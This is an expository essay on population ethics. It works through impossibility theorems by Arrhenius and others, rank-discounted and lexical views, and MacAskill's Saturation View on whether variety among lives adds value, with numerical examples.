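Of the views discussed here, only the total view and geometrism avoid the Sadistic Conclusion. Bossert and colleagues prove that a large class of functions, including variable-value, critical-level and rank-discounted views, imply it if they avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. The proof assumes that as more people at one welfare level join a population, the population becomes almost as good or bad as if everyone were at that level. Geometrism does not satisfy this assumption because the best-off people keep their full weight however many others are added.

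A defender could say that adding 100 lives at welfare level 1 turns a population in which everyone flourishes into one in which hardly anyone does. But the 100 added people harm nobody and have lives worth living, while the person at −10 would have been better off never existing, if such a comparison makes sense.

Asheim and Zuber focus on a more extreme result, the *Very Sadistic Conclusion*, which is the claim that for any population of terrible lives, some population of good lives is worse. Critical-level views imply this if the critical level is above zero. With a critical level of 5, for example, 10 lives at −100 have a value of −1,050, while 263 lives at 1 have a value of −1,052. Rank discounting avoids the conclusion because adding more lives at the same level can reduce total value only by a limited amount. If the critical level c is 0, any population of good lives also has positive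 value.

Asheim and Zuber also show that rank discounting can limit how sadistic the remaining comparisons are. If we add one life at −600 to the 10 lives at 100, the value falls to about −12. Adding any number of lives at 1 instead leaves it above 9. The worst-off person always has the most weight, so their suffering still counts heavily in a large population. Under averaging, one life at −600 makes almost no difference to the value of a million lives at 100, while adding enough lives at 1 can bring the average close to 1. To guarantee a limit for every starting population, however, they have to assume an upper bound on how much any one life can contribute.

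### How quickly should extra lives lose value?

A factor of 0.9 makes the arithmetic easy but discounts additional lives too heavily. With this factor, Ng's function ranks 10 lives at 100 above ten billion lives at 65, by 651 to 650. A factor closer to 1 avoids this but brings the function closer to the total view. With a factor of 0.9999, the 10 lives are worth about 1,000 and the 2,000 lives at 1 are worth about 1,813, so the function now ranks the larger population in our example higher. It still avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, because lives at 1 can't be worth more than 10,000 altogether, however many there are.

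Spears and Stefánsson (2024), in *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests*, argue that any plausible factor must be extremely close to 1. They think that the existence of a happy professor today would not make the world worse, even if humanity has a vast future in which most people are much better off than the professor. This judgement limits how quickly extra lives can lose value.

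Suppose a trillion people each have a welfare of 100, and we add one person with a welfare of 50. Under Ng's function, this makes things worse unless f(n) has a limit of at least about 800 billion. At that limit, about 107 billion lives at 1 are better than a billion lives at 100. On the total view, just over 100 billion would be enough, so the two views hardly differ in this case.

Spears and Stefánsson conclude that someone who rejects the total view only because of the Repugnant Conclusion should find many of these alternatives' verdicts just as repugnant. One could deny that future lives could be so much better than the professor's, or accept that the professor makes the world slightly worse. One could also reply that only the fully general conclusion matters. But Spears and Budolfson argue in *Repugnant conclusions* that every plausible ranking implies some instance of the Repugnant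 Conclusion, so a few repugnant verdicts may not be a reason to prefer one view to another.

### Different lives at the same welfare level

Tarsney and Thomas note that all the views they consider, including averaging, variable-value views and rank discounting, depend only on how many people are at each welfare level. The same is true of geometrism. Ng's function gives 10 people at welfare level 100 a value of about 651, whether their lives are identical moment by moment or completely different. The tenth life adds less than the first even if it is unlike any life before it, and it adds no less than that if it is an exact duplicate.

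These functions therefore don't capture the idea that a good is worth less when it repeats one that already exists. Hurka's comparison with endangered species arguably fits that idea better than his own formula does. We work to save the last tigers because there are so few tigers, even though there are many other animals. A function that followed the comparison closely would count the lives of each kind, which requires a way to decide when two lives are of the same kind.

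## Can any ranking of populations satisfy all our judgements?

Every function described so far for ranking populations has implications that many people reject. Finding a new function may not solve this, because philosophers have proved that some sets of plausible judgements about populations contradict each other, so no function could satisfy them all.

### The mere addition paradox

Parfit's *mere addition paradox* (1984) leads towards the Repugnant Conclusion without requiring us to add up welfare. Suppose 10 people are at welfare 100. We then add 10 people at 50, who have good lives and don't affect anyone else. This doesn't seem to make things worse. Next, we move all 20 people to 80. The total rises from 1,500 to 1,600, the average rises from 75 to 80, and the inequality disappears, so this seems to make things better.

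Each time we repeat these two changes, the number of people doubles and their welfare falls by a fifth. After 21 rounds, there are about 21 million people at a welfare level of 0.9, whose lives are barely worth living.

One problem is that "not worse than" is not transitive, so we can't link the rounds together. Arrhenius, in *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*, quotes Parfit's example about careers. Being a doctor may be no worse for you than being a writer, and being a slightly less successful writer may be no worse than being a doctor. But being the less successful writer is worse than being the more successful one. Another problem is that adding people at 50 creates inequality, which egalitarians may think makes things worse.

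We can reduce both problems by making the original 10 people slightly better off when we add the others. This makes it more plausible that the larger population is at least as good as the original, and "at least as good as" is transitive.

### A contradiction from four conditions

One of Arrhenius's theorems shows that no ranking of populations can satisfy these four conditions:

- *Quality.* Some population of equally excellent lives is at least as good as any population of lives barely worth living.
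- *Dominance Addition.* If we make everyone in a population better off and add people with good lives, the result is at least as good as the original population.
- *Inequality Aversion.* Suppose some people are at a high level and others at a low level. If there are enough people at the low level, it is at least as good to move everyone to any given level in between.
- *Egalitarian Dominance.* If two populations are the same size, and everyone in one is at the same level, which is higher than anyone's level in the other, the first population is better.

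Inequality Aversion is weaker than it sounds. Arrhenius points out that a theory can satisfy it even if 100 people must rise from 0 to 10 to make up for one person falling from 20 to 10. The condition mainly rules out theories on which no number of gains to the worst-off could make up for a loss to the best-off.

Thomas gives a short proof in *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*. Suppose lives at welfare levels 1, 2 and 3 are all barely worth living, and 10 lives at level 100 are a population of the kind Quality describes.

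1. Raise the 10 people to 101 and add many people at 1. By Dominance Addition, the result is at least as good as the 10 lives at 100, however many people we add.
2. Move everyone to 2. By Inequality Aversion, this is at least as good as the previous population if we added enough people. Suppose 990 is enough, so there are now 1,000 people.
3. Raise everyone from 2 to 3. By Egalitarian Dominance, this is better.

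By transitivity, these three comparisons imply that 1,000 lives at 3 are better than 10 lives at 100. But Quality implies that the 10 lives are at least as good, which is a contradiction. If a ranking requires more than 990 people in the second step, we can add more in the first.

### Does another value function help?

The proof relies only on which populations are better than others, so it applies to every value function, additive or not. Taking the square root or logarithm of total welfare doesn't avoid the contradiction, because it leaves the ranking of risk-free outcomes unchanged. A function can avoid the contradiction only by violating one of the conditions.

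| View | 10 lives at 100 | 10 at 101 and 990 at 1 | 1,000 at 2 | 1,000 at 3 | Condition it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | Quality |
| Average | 100 | 2 | 2 | 3 | Dominance Addition |
| Critical level 5 | 950 | −3,000 | −3,000 | −2,000 | Dominance Addition |
| Ng's function, factor 0.9 | 651 | 20 | 20 | 30 | Dominance Addition |
| Rank discounting, factor 0.9 | 586 | 9 | 18 | 27 | Dominance Addition |
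| Geometrism, factor 0.9 | 651 | 661 | 20 | 30 | Inequality Aversion |

Geometrism would still violate Inequality Aversion if we added more people, because it never gives lives at 2 a combined value above 20. Arrhenius (1999), in *An Impossibility Theorem in Population Axiology with Weak Ordering Assumptions*, also mentions a rule that ranks all populations as equally good and breaks only Egalitarian Dominance. We need all four conditions for the contradiction, since for each of them there is a ranking that breaks only that one.

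Of the conditions, these views most often violate Dominance Addition. On the average view, for example, raising 10 people from 100 to 101 and adding someone at 80 makes things worse, because the average falls to about 99. Yet the original people are all better off and the newcomer has a good life, so it is hard to say whom the change is worse for. That is a reason to keep the condition, but one could still reject it because of the inequality the change creates, or because one values variety among lives.

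### A stronger theorem

Someone who accepts the Repugnant Conclusion can reject Quality, so Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, proves a theorem meant to trouble these people too. It concerns the *Very Repugnant Conclusion*, the claim that for any population of excellent lives and any number of terrible lives, a population of those terrible lives and enough lives barely worth living would be better than the excellent lives.

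The total view implies this. For example, it ranks a population with 10 lives at −100 and 2,001 lives at 1 (total 1,001) above one with 10 lives at 100 (total 1,000). Someone might accept the Repugnant Conclusion but reject this one because they think suffering matters more than happiness. But giving suffering a fixed extra weight does not avoid the conclusion. If suffering counts double, adding 1,000 more lives at 1 makes the first population rank higher again.

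The stronger theorem keeps Egalitarian Dominance and adds four other conditions:

- *General Non-Extreme Priority.* A slight loss to one person, at any level, can be made up for by raising enough other people from barely good lives to excellent ones.
- *Non-Elitism.* A slight loss to one of the best-off people can be made up for by raising enough worse-off people to that person's new level.
- *Weak Non-Sadism.* There is some number of terrible lives such that adding any number of good lives is at least as good as adding them.
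- *Weak Quality Addition.* There is some number of terrible lives such that, whatever population already exists, adding enough excellent lives is at least as good as adding those terrible lives and any number of barely good ones.

Thomas found a mistake in Arrhenius's proof, which works only with this slightly stronger version of Weak Quality Addition.

The proof applies the conditions about slight losses repeatedly. A person's welfare can fall from 101 to 2 in 99 steps of one unit, and under Non-Elitism, gains to enough worse-off people can make up for each step. The number of people who must gain may be enormous, but it is finite. Non-Elitism therefore yields a form of Inequality Aversion, even though each application involves only a slight loss. The total view breaks Weak Quality Addition, while average and critical-level views break Weak Non-Sadism.

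### Accepting the Repugnant Conclusion

In 2021, Stéphane Zuber and 28 other authors declared that a theory does not have to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion to be minimally adequate. They did not claim that the conclusion is true. In *Impossible Ethics*, Moberger (2024) suggests that our intuitions against it may be unreliable because we struggle to imagine large numbers, or misunderstand what lives barely worth living would be like. He adds that the other conditions in an impossibility theorem can serve as premises in an argument against the condition that rules out the Repugnant Conclusion.

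Spears and Budolfson claim that every plausible ranking implies some instance of the Repugnant Conclusion, which also supports accepting the conclusion. *Why Variable-Population Social Orderings Cannot Escape the Repugnant Conclusion* (2019) notes that the usual definition leaves out cases where some people exist whichever option we choose. Suppose 1,000 such people each have a welfare of −100. Adding 10 people at 100 raises the average to about −98, but adding 2,000 people at 1 raises it to about −33. So even the average view sometimes ranks adding many lives barely worth living above adding a few excellent ones.

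This is a strong reply to the theorem that relies on Quality. But Arrhenius's stronger theorem remains a problem, because accepting the Repugnant Conclusion doesn't commit us to the view that barely good lives can make up for any amount of terrible suffering.

### Goods that outrank any quantity of others

Someone who prefers Haydn's life to an oyster life of any length might similarly hold that enough excellent lives are better than any number of lives barely worth living. Philosophers call such views *lexical*, because they rank options by higher goods first, much as a dictionary orders words by their first letter.

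Thornley, in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology (Independently of Finite Fine-Grainedness)*, describes a simple view called Lexical Totalism. It gives each life one number for higher goods, such as love, autonomy and meaning, and another for lower goods, such as sensual pleasure, then adds up each kind separately across people. The population with more higher goods is better, and lower goods only break ties. If each excellent life is (10, 0) and each barely good life is (0, 1), then 10 excellent lives total (100, 0), which is better than a trillion barely good lives, which total (0, 1 trillion).

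Lexical Totalism is separable and still adds up value, but it violates the Archimedean axiom. No sum of real numbers could give the same ranking, because enough copies of any positive number, however small, exceed any fixed total.

Lexical Totalism violates Inequality Aversion, since no gain in lower goods makes up for a loss of higher ones. But it satisfies all five conditions of the stronger theorem. It can do this because it rejects a further assumption Arrhenius makes, *Finite Fine-Grainedness*, which says that we can get from any welfare level to any other in a finite number of slight steps. Arrhenius supports this assumption by imagining that we repeatedly shorten a life by a minute or two, or add some minor pain. On Lexical Totalism, no loss of love or meaning is slight. Slight losses reduce only lower goods, so no number of them can turn an excellent life into a barely good one.

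Thornley replies that our actions always carry some risk, and that we can make slight changes to probabilities even if we can't make slight changes to welfare. For example, we can go from certainty of Haydn's life to certainty of the oyster's in 1,000 steps, each raising the chance of the oyster's life by 0.1 percentage points. Thornley replaces Arrhenius's slight losses with slightly greater risks of a loss, and proves that no ranking of risky options satisfies the revised conditions, whether or not Finite Fine-Grainedness is true.

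The revised conditions are hard for a lexical view to reject. Raising one person's chance of losing an excellent life by 0.1 percentage points lowers expected higher goods by 0.01, and Lexical Totalism implies that no amount of lower goods for other people could justify the added risk. But we routinely accept small risks to people's lives for minor pleasures, as when we drive to a party.

### Excellent lives and hellish ones

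Baker (2025) argues in *Non-Archimedean population axiologies* that lexical views face problems even in cases without risk. The argument begins with a series of lives that contain only pain. The first is a long life of agony, and the last is one second of barely noticeable pain. Each life is either half a second shorter than the one before or has slightly milder pain.

Suppose enough hellish lives would be worse than any number of barely bad ones. Given separability and transitivity, a series of lives running from hellish to barely bad must then contain two neighbouring lives where ten billion of the milder one would not be worse than one of the other. Baker finds this implausible and concludes that, for any number of hellish lives, some number of barely bad lives would be worse.

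Now suppose that 10 excellent lives are better than any number of barely good ones, and take a trillion hellish lives.

1. Some number of barely bad lives is worse than the trillion hellish lives.
2. Enough barely good lives can outweigh those barely bad lives, so that the two groups together are better than nobody existing.
3. If we replace the barely good lives with the 10 excellent ones, the population gets better.
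4. If we replace the barely bad lives with the trillion hellish ones, it gets better again.

So a population of 10 excellent lives and a trillion hellish ones is better than nobody existing, and the same argument works for any number of hellish lives. Baker calls this the *Repugnant Elitist Conclusion*.

Defenders of lexical views could accept a sudden jump somewhere in the series of painful lives. Baker considers this their most plausible option, but it implies that one excellent life and any number of barely bad lives is not a bad population. They could instead claim that no number of barely good lives can outweigh even one barely bad life, but it's unclear why, if each barely good life makes things better.

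In *A Dilemma for Lexical and Archimedean Views in Population Axiology*, Thornley argues that lexical views must accept either a jump between slightly different good lives or very widespread gaps in the ranking. Thornley adds that views without lexical priority face a similar dilemma, so the jumps alone may not be a good reason to reject lexical views. The Repugnant Elitist Conclusion is a more serious problem, because it allows a few excellent lives to make up for unlimited torment.

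### Gaps and vague boundaries

Arrhenius's theorems don't assume that we can compare every two populations. Treating some pairs as incomparable avoids the theorems only if those pairs include some where his conditions require one population to be at least as good as the other.

In his last work on the subject, Parfit proposed that two populations can be "imprecisely equally" good. He thought, for example, that neither Einstein nor Bach was the greater genius, but that they weren't precisely equal either. In one of his population cases, some people's welfare falls from 101 to 99 while others' rises from 95 to 99. He suggested that the best things in life get slightly worse while equality and total welfare improve, so the two populations are only imprecisely equally good. Because this relation is not transitive, we then can't link this step with others to reach the Repugnant Conclusion.

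Arrhenius replies that the best things in life could be just as good in both populations, with only the pains shared more equally. A life could also have sixty splendid years, followed by twenty years so horrible that the whole life is barely worth living. Parfit's proposal doesn't clearly rule out that a huge population of such lives is better than any excellent population. If such a population is better, Egalitarian Dominance implies that an equally large population of drab lives at a slightly higher level of welfare is better still.

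One gap is also not enough. Suppose we keep Quality, Dominance Addition and Egalitarian Dominance, and doubt only that moving everyone to 2 is at least as good. The 10 people at 101 and 990 at 1 are at least as good as 10 lives at 100, which are at least as good as 1,000 lives at 3, which are better than 1,000 lives at 2. Moving everyone to 2 is therefore definitely worse, so there is no gap. Eckersley (2019) proves in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* that gaps must affect at least two of the conditions in such a cycle.

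Another possibility is that the boundary is vague. Suppose that adding enough people could always make up for lowering everyone's welfare by one unit. Ninety-seven such steps would lead from lives at 100 to lives at 3. Thomas (2016), in *Topics in Population Ethics*, compares some arguments of this kind to the *sorites* paradox. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, but we don't conclude that a single grain is a heap. Similarly, extra people may eventually stop making up for lower welfare, even if there is no definite point at which this happens.

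Vagueness weakens the theorems, but it doesn't provide a satisfactory replacement for the total view. Thomas shows this by arguing against a view of Parfit's, on which enough excellent lives outrank any number of much poorer ones but each extra good life adds undiminished value. Suppose we can have ten million barely good lives for certain, or a gamble with a 1 per cent chance of an excellent population and a 99 per cent chance of one million barely good lives. If the certain option is better, replacing the one million lives with the excellent population must be worth less than a hundred times as much as adding nine million barely good lives. But adding 900 million barely good lives is worth exactly a hundred times as much as adding nine million. So 901 million barely good lives must be better than the excellent population, which contradicts the view. Thomas uses a far larger margin than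 a hundred, so saying that the values are imprecise doesn't avoid the problem.

### Which kind of coherence is at stake?

The theorems show that some of our considered moral judgements conflict, which casts doubt on the requirement that a value function fit those judgements. They don't show that a value function must be inconsistent or leave some outcomes without a definite value, since the total view has neither fault for finite populations.

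Arrhenius raises the worry that no moral theory can be justified if our most carefully considered beliefs are inconsistent. In reply, Moberger describes a lottery with a trillion tickets and one winner. We can be very confident of each ticket that it will lose, even though we know that these judgements can't all be true. This doesn't make us bad at judging whether a ticket will lose. It would be much more disturbing to discover that 1 + 1 = 2 contradicts 2 + 2 = 4, because we think we have conclusive reasons for both.

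Moberger thinks the conditions in population ethics are more like the claims about lottery tickets. They are general principles about every possible population, so one could be false in a few strange cases and still be right about ordinary ones. This is a good reason not to distrust all our moral judgements. But a value function has to rank the strange cases too, and we can't learn from the theorems which principle to give up.

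## Can a value function give weight to variety?

The rankings of populations discussed so far depend only on how many lives there are at each welfare level. A function that gives weight to variety needs more information and has to violate principles that almost all theories of population satisfy.

### Why most theories prefer copies

Forethought's draft compares two worlds. In Variety, a vast number of people lead very good lives that differ enormously from one another, and the best lives are only slightly better than the worst. Homogeneity has just as many people, but each lives an exact copy of the best life in Variety.

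Two principles together imply that Homogeneity is better. According to *Pareto*, applied to outcomes without risk, one outcome is better overall than another if the same people exist in both and it is better for some of them and worse for none. According to *Anonymity*, two outcomes are equally good if they contain the same number of people at each welfare level. We can see how the principles combine by shrinking Variety to three people.

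1. Three people live very different lives at 10, 9 and 8.
2. Raise all three to 10, but keep their lives just as different. By Pareto, this is better.
3. Replace them with three copies of the best life. Everyone is still at 10, so by Anonymity this is exactly as good as the previous step.

So three copies of the best life are better than the three different lives. The argument doesn't depend on adding up values, and average and critical-level views also imply its conclusion. Egalitarian views do too, since the copies are equally well off.

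MacAskill calls this the *monoculture problem*. Under such theories, the best use of a fixed stock of resources is to find whichever life produces the most welfare per unit of resources and copy it as often as possible. He thinks this could become feasible if digital minds are possible. A reader of Forethought's newsletter asked why several kinds of life could not be equally efficient. They could, but a mixture of them would then be only as good as copies of one, not better.

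Someone who prefers Variety can keep Pareto and give up just Anonymity only if different people exist in the two worlds. They would then deny that three copies at 10 are as good as three different lives at 10. If the same three people could live either way, Pareto alone implies that the copies are better, because two people gain and nobody loses.

### Reasons to value variety

MacAskill asks us to imagine a wonderful moment, such as a flash of creative insight, that is better than anything humanity has yet experienced. This moment never happens, because the resources for it go into endless repeats of another moment that is very slightly better. He feels that such a world has lost something.

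The idea is old. According to the *principle of plenitude*, a perfectly good and powerful God would want to create many forms of worthwhile life instead of only the best one. MacAskill finds versions of this principle in Plato, Plotinus, Leibniz and Arthur Lovejoy. Some readers objected that his own proposal was therefore not new. In his follow-up to Forethought's draft, he agrees that the idea is old and mentions that Eliezer Yudkowsky had also written about it. He claims novelty only for formalizing the idea and showing that the resulting theory also helps with other problems, such as the Repugnant Conclusion.

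He also argues that the first instance of something often seems to have special value. Michelangelo's *David* seems more valuable than any replica, and the first journey to the South Pole seems a greater achievement than the thousandth. But these examples may be weak evidence about the value of experiences. A replica of *David* involves less creativity than the original, whereas a copied experience can be just as good for whoever has it.

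He also argues from variety within one life. If we would rather live through many wonderful experiences than repeat the best one forever, and if we should judge an outcome as though we had to live every life in it, then variety across lives is good too. A commenter on *Population ethics and the value of variety* calls this rule "Live Every Life Once" and notes that it can also favour uniformity, when uniformity is what we prefer within a life. If a person's life goes better when they keep to one religion, the rule implies that it is better for Alice and Bob to share a religion than to practise different ones.

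The post suggests that the value of repeating a good depends on the good. If a pill erased your memory of an experience before you repeated it, eating the same ice cream again would plausibly be worth as much as the first time, watching the same great film again might be worth less, and composing the same song again would be horrible. If that is right, a value function should discount some repeated goods and count others in full.

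We may also prefer Variety simply because it helps people learn and explore, or because we are unsure which lives are best and so want a mixture. MacAskill accepts both points but thinks Homogeneity is worse even after allowing for them. Some of his readers don't share this intuition, and he grants that the theory probably won't persuade them much.

### The Saturation View

MacAskill published the Saturation View on 24 April 2026 as a first draft, based on work with Christian Tarsney. He expects it to contain errors and to change. According to Forethought's summary, a joint paper is in progress. No later version seems to have appeared by early October 2026.

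The theory starts with a map of all possible types of experience, on which similar types are close together. An experience's type includes features such as its emotional quality, complexity and content, but not its welfare level. Each good experience lights up its own point on the map and, more weakly, the points nearby. As a region gets brighter, further experiences there add less light. The value of a world depends on how much of the map is lit and how brightly.

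| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| T | The map, meaning the set of all possible types |
| tᵢ and uᵢ | The type and welfare of experience i |
| s | Any point on the map |
| d(t, s) | The distance between two types, which is smaller the more similar they are |
| R(u) | The reach of an experience with welfare u, meaning how far its light extends |
| κ | The falloff, which is 1 at the experience's own type and drops to 0 at the edge of its reach |
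| f(u) | The intensity an experience adds at its own type, which in the simplest version is just its welfare |
| I⁺(s) | The total intensity at s from all good experiences |
| φ | The saturation function, which turns intensity into brightness between 0 and 1 |
| C(s) | The cap, meaning how much value s can contribute when fully lit |
| μ | A measure of the size of each region of the map |

The intensity at a point is a sum over the good experiences:

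I⁺(s) = f(u₁) × κ(d(t₁, s)/R(u₁)) + … + f(uₙ) × κ(d(tₙ, s)/R(uₙ)).

Bad experiences produce a separate intensity, I⁻(s), calculated in the same way from the size of their negative welfare. The value of the world is

V = ∫ C(s) φ(I⁺(s)) dμ(s) − ∫ C(s) φ(I⁻(s)) dμ(s),

where each integral runs over the whole of T. An integral does for a continuous map what a sum does for a finite list, so the formula still adds up contributions. But they are the contributions of points on the map, and one experience's effect on them depends on which others exist. The theory therefore isn't additive over experiences, although the values of two populations do add up if they light no points in common.

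The saturation function φ is concave and approaches 1 without exceeding it. If f is plain welfare, one possible choice is

φ(x) = x / (1 + xᵏ)^(1/k),

where a larger k keeps the function close to a straight line for longer. With k at 10, it departs from a straight line by only about one part in 10,000 when a point is half lit. MacAskill prefers functions of this kind, because he thinks that the total view gets ordinary cases roughly right and that repetition matters only when there are huge numbers of near-duplicates. He also suggests that each experience should light only a tiny part of the map. Filling the map would then take trillions upon trillions of different kinds of experience.

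### A map with nine cells

MacAskill illustrates the theory with a map of only nine types, arranged in a three-by-three grid. The central cell is for experiences with welfare between −0.01 and 0.01, and the eight outer cells are for better or worse ones. He divides the welfare of an experience in an outer cell equally among that cell and all the cells that touch it, including diagonally. The welfare is therefore spread over six cells if the experience is in the middle of an edge and four if it is in a corner. The welfare of an experience in the central cell stays in that cell. Every cell has a cap of 1, and φ(x) = x/(x + 1).

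Ten experiences of the same middle-edge type, each with a welfare of 6, have a total welfare of 60. They light six cells, each with an intensity of 10 and a brightness of 10/11, so their value is 6 × 10/11, or about 5.45.

If five of them move to the middle-edge type on the opposite side, each group of five has a total welfare of 30 and adds 5 to each of its six cells. Both groups add to the three cells in the middle of the grid, so those cells still have an intensity of 10, while the other six have 5. The value is 3 × 10/11 + 6 × 5/6, or about 7.73.

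| Ten experiences | Total welfare | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Ten at 6, all of one type | 60 | 5.45 |
| Five at 6 and five at 6 of the opposite type | 60 | 7.73 |
| Five at 6 and five at 5 of the opposite type | 55 | 7.62 |
| Five at 6 and five at 0.3 of the opposite type | 31.5 | 5.62 |

The third row, a small version of Variety, ranks above ten copies of the best experience even though it contains less welfare. No number of copies of a single type can reach a value of 6, but a world with experiences of every type can come as close to 9 as we like.

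In the last row, half of the experiences are barely a twentieth as good as the others, yet this world still ranks above the ten copies. Few people who value variety would accept that ranking. It happens because the chosen φ saturates very quickly. A single experience at 6 is worth 3, and an exact copy adds only 1, whereas MacAskill thinks a second copy should add almost as much as the first. The nine-cell model shows how the theory works, but it greatly exaggerates how much variety matters in small populations.

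### Blocking the route to the Repugnant Conclusion

We can use the same map to follow the steps of the mere addition paradox. We start with ten experiences of each outer type, all at welfare 6.

| World | Total welfare | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 80 experiences at 6 | 480 | 8.81 |
| The same 80 at 6.1, and a trillion at 0.001 | About 1 billion | 8.83 |
| All of these experiences at 0.002 | About 2 billion | Just under 1 |

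The first change is an improvement, because everything that already existed gets better and the new experiences are good. The second change also seems to be an improvement, because it raises the total and the average and removes all inequality. But on this map every experience at 0.002 belongs in the central cell, and that cell can't contribute more than 1.

According to MacAskill, we accept the second change because we overlook the loss of variety. He replaces the usual principles with versions that apply only when the types of experience stay the same. With types fixed, making everyone better off and adding good experiences is never worse, and raising average welfare while reducing inequality is always better. These versions don't lead to the Repugnant Conclusion, because the experiences in the outer cells can't fall to 0.002 without changing type.

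The drawback is that the theory violates three of Arrhenius's four conditions in their original form. One is Egalitarian Dominance, under which a population of equals is better than one of the same size in which everyone is worse off. All six views compared earlier satisfy it. In the nine-cell model, ten experiences of a single type at 6.1 are worth about 5.46, less than the 7.73 of the mixed world in which everything is at 6. Anyone who values variety enough to accept less welfare for it must reject this condition in some cases, whatever function they use.

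A different problem comes from one condition of Arrhenius's stronger theorem, General Non-Extreme Priority, which requires that large enough gains to enough people can always make up for a slight loss to one person. No bounded theory of this kind can guarantee that, because once the relevant region is nearly full, even enormous gains there add very little. MacAskill proposes a weaker condition that applies only when the people who gain have experiences in a region that isn't nearly full.

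### Is low-welfare confinement chosen for its result?

The model blocks the Repugnant Conclusion only because it keeps barely good experiences in one cell. The general assumption, which MacAskill calls *low-welfare confinement*, is that the upper limit on the value of worlds of barely good experiences is strictly lower than the upper limit for worlds of better experiences.

Valuing variety isn't enough without this assumption. Suppose that experiences at 0.001 could be of any of the nine types, each adding intensity only to its own cell. Then 50,000 of them in every cell would give each cell an intensity of 50, and the world would be worth 9 × 50/51, or about 8.82, which is more than the 8.81 of the world with 80 experiences at 6. The total view would rank the world with 80 experiences higher, by 480 to 450. So without confinement, the function can favour barely good experiences even more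 strongly than the total view does.

Confinement could hold because barely good experiences come in few types, because they light very small areas, or because the regions they can light have low caps. MacAskill defends confinement in two ways.

His first defence is that the map doesn't describe anything independent of value. He describes types, distances and reach as "mathematical structures that generate the axiology we want". Since we find the Repugnant Conclusion repugnant, he argues, we should draw the map to avoid it. He adds that a future of barely good experiences seems a terrible loss even before we think about the Repugnant Conclusion, since nothing in it is truly wonderful. This is an acceptable way to build a theory, but the result can't explain why the conclusion is false, because its falsehood was one of the reasons for drawing the map that way.

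The other defence appeals to an ordinary notion of similarity. Welfare levels between zero and barely good are a tiny part of the range of welfare, so the experiences at those levels may be a tiny part of the range of experiences. This defence fits badly with MacAskill's rule that welfare isn't part of a type. If the same type of experience can occur at many levels of welfare, a narrow range of welfare might still contain most of the types.

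His better argument is that some types of experience have no barely good form. A bike ride can be only just worth having, but he thinks a creative insight or an appreciation of the sublime can't be. This is plausible for the most intense experiences, but solving an easy crossword clue might count as a very minor creative insight. There may also be at least as many kinds of dull experience as of wonderful ones, though nobody has a way to count them that would settle this.

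The argument also fails if the theory applies to whole lives. A life can contain both ecstasy and agony and be barely worth living overall, so such lives can be as varied as excellent ones. MacAskill prefers to apply the theory to experiences instead. A huge population of these lives that mix ecstasy and agony may then be better than any population of excellent ones, but he doesn't find this version of the conclusion repugnant.

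Other theories limit the value of large, barely happy populations without a map of this kind. *Eigenism* (2026), for instance, divides the credit for shared information among everyone who carries it, so newcomers who bring little new information can add only a limited amount of value.

### Who benefits from variety?

Elliott Thornley thinks Homogeneity is obviously better. Moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes some people's lives worse without making anyone's life better. We could point out to those people that the universe is now more varied, but neither they nor anyone else would benefit from the added variety.

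MacAskill replies that the value of variety concerns the pattern of welfare across the world and is not meant to be a benefit to particular people. He adds that a strict Pareto principle would also rule out any value in art, knowledge or the natural environment beyond what these do for people. That is true, but many utilitarians already deny that such things have value of their own, so they will not count this implication against the principle.

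His other reply is that the same complaint could arise within a single life. If you choose a varied life over endless repeats of your best moment, most of your experiences will be less than perfect. During one of them, you could complain that nobody gains from this, but we would reply that your life as a whole is richer. MacAskill suggests treating all beings as parts of one collective person, so that we can give the same reply about the world. Broome has described the opposite approach, which treats every moment of experience separately and leads most naturally to the total view.

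The comparison leaves out an important difference in who benefits. When variety improves a life, the person living it benefits. Variety across lives has no such beneficiary unless the collective person really exists, and MacAskill says he wouldn't want to rely too heavily on the metaphysics.

*The Reified Referent* develops this objection with a case in which nobody is worse off. Two people, A and B, live in sealed rooms and will never learn of each other. In one world, A gets a foot massage and B eats a wonderful meal. In the other, both eat such a meal. The massage and the meal are equally good, so neither person has any reason to prefer one world to the other, yet the Saturation View ranks the first higher. The difference would be tiny on the version MacAskill prefers, since two meals come nowhere near filling a region, but it wouldn't be zero. The post argues that we can make sense of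 this ranking only by imagining a spectator who looks into both rooms and enjoys the contrast.

The post then asks whether the total view also needs an imaginary spectator, since nobody experiences the sum of everyone's welfare. It argues that adding merely counts what people feel, as we might count votes for where to have dinner, whereas discounting repeats gives the spectator a vote. Commenters reply that adding is one method among others, so whoever chooses it has made a judgement that none of the voters made. This seems right, but the total view never ranks one world above another when everyone is equally well off in both. The Saturation View does, so its defenders must accept that an outcome can be better without being better for anyone.

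The comments on *Population ethics and the value of variety* discuss a case with more at stake, in which we can rescue either eleven identical people or ten different ones. The identical people can argue that there is one more of them. The post's author replies that identical people might put less value on themselves. He thinks if there were a hundred copies and one person who was different, the copies might prefer to save that person. Saving that person would then at least respect the copies' wishes, but not everyone in their position would agree. If the saturation function is almost linear at first, saving the eleven would still have more value unless a huge number of similar people already existed.

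### Inequality and unusual people

A commenter named Vitalik raised a worry about equality. If a billion people all live the same medium-good life and we get more resources, the Saturation View might imply that we should give all of the extra resources to one person, because the world is full of medium-good lives but doesn't yet contain a wealthy tycoon.

MacAskill accepts that this can happen, but only if the extra resources change what the person's life is like. Making someone better off doesn't alone create a new type. He also claims that inequality is never good if we hold variety fixed. Suppose two experiences have the same type. If intensity is proportional to welfare, welfare levels of 2 and 10 are as good as two levels of 6, since each pair adds up to 12. If intensity is the square root of welfare, the equal pair is better, with a total intensity of about 4.9 compared with 4.6.

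MacAskill's claim is correct in the nine-cell model, where all experiences of a type light the same cells. But the full theory allows an experience's reach to grow with its welfare. If an experience with welfare 10 lights distant points that it wouldn't light at welfare 6, then two experiences with welfare 2 and 10 can be better than two with welfare 6 each, even though neither has changed type. To keep his claim, MacAskill would have to restrict how reach depends on welfare.

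The theory can also favour people with unusual lives. Suppose each type of life contributes only to its own cell, nine people live the same type of life at welfare level 1, and one person lives a unique life at level 2. Raising one of the nine from 1 to 2 increases the value of their shared cell from 9/10 to 10/11, a gain of about 0.009. Raising the unusual person from 2 to 2.1 adds about 0.011. On this theory, it is therefore better to help the unusual person, who is already better off and gains only a tenth as much welfare.

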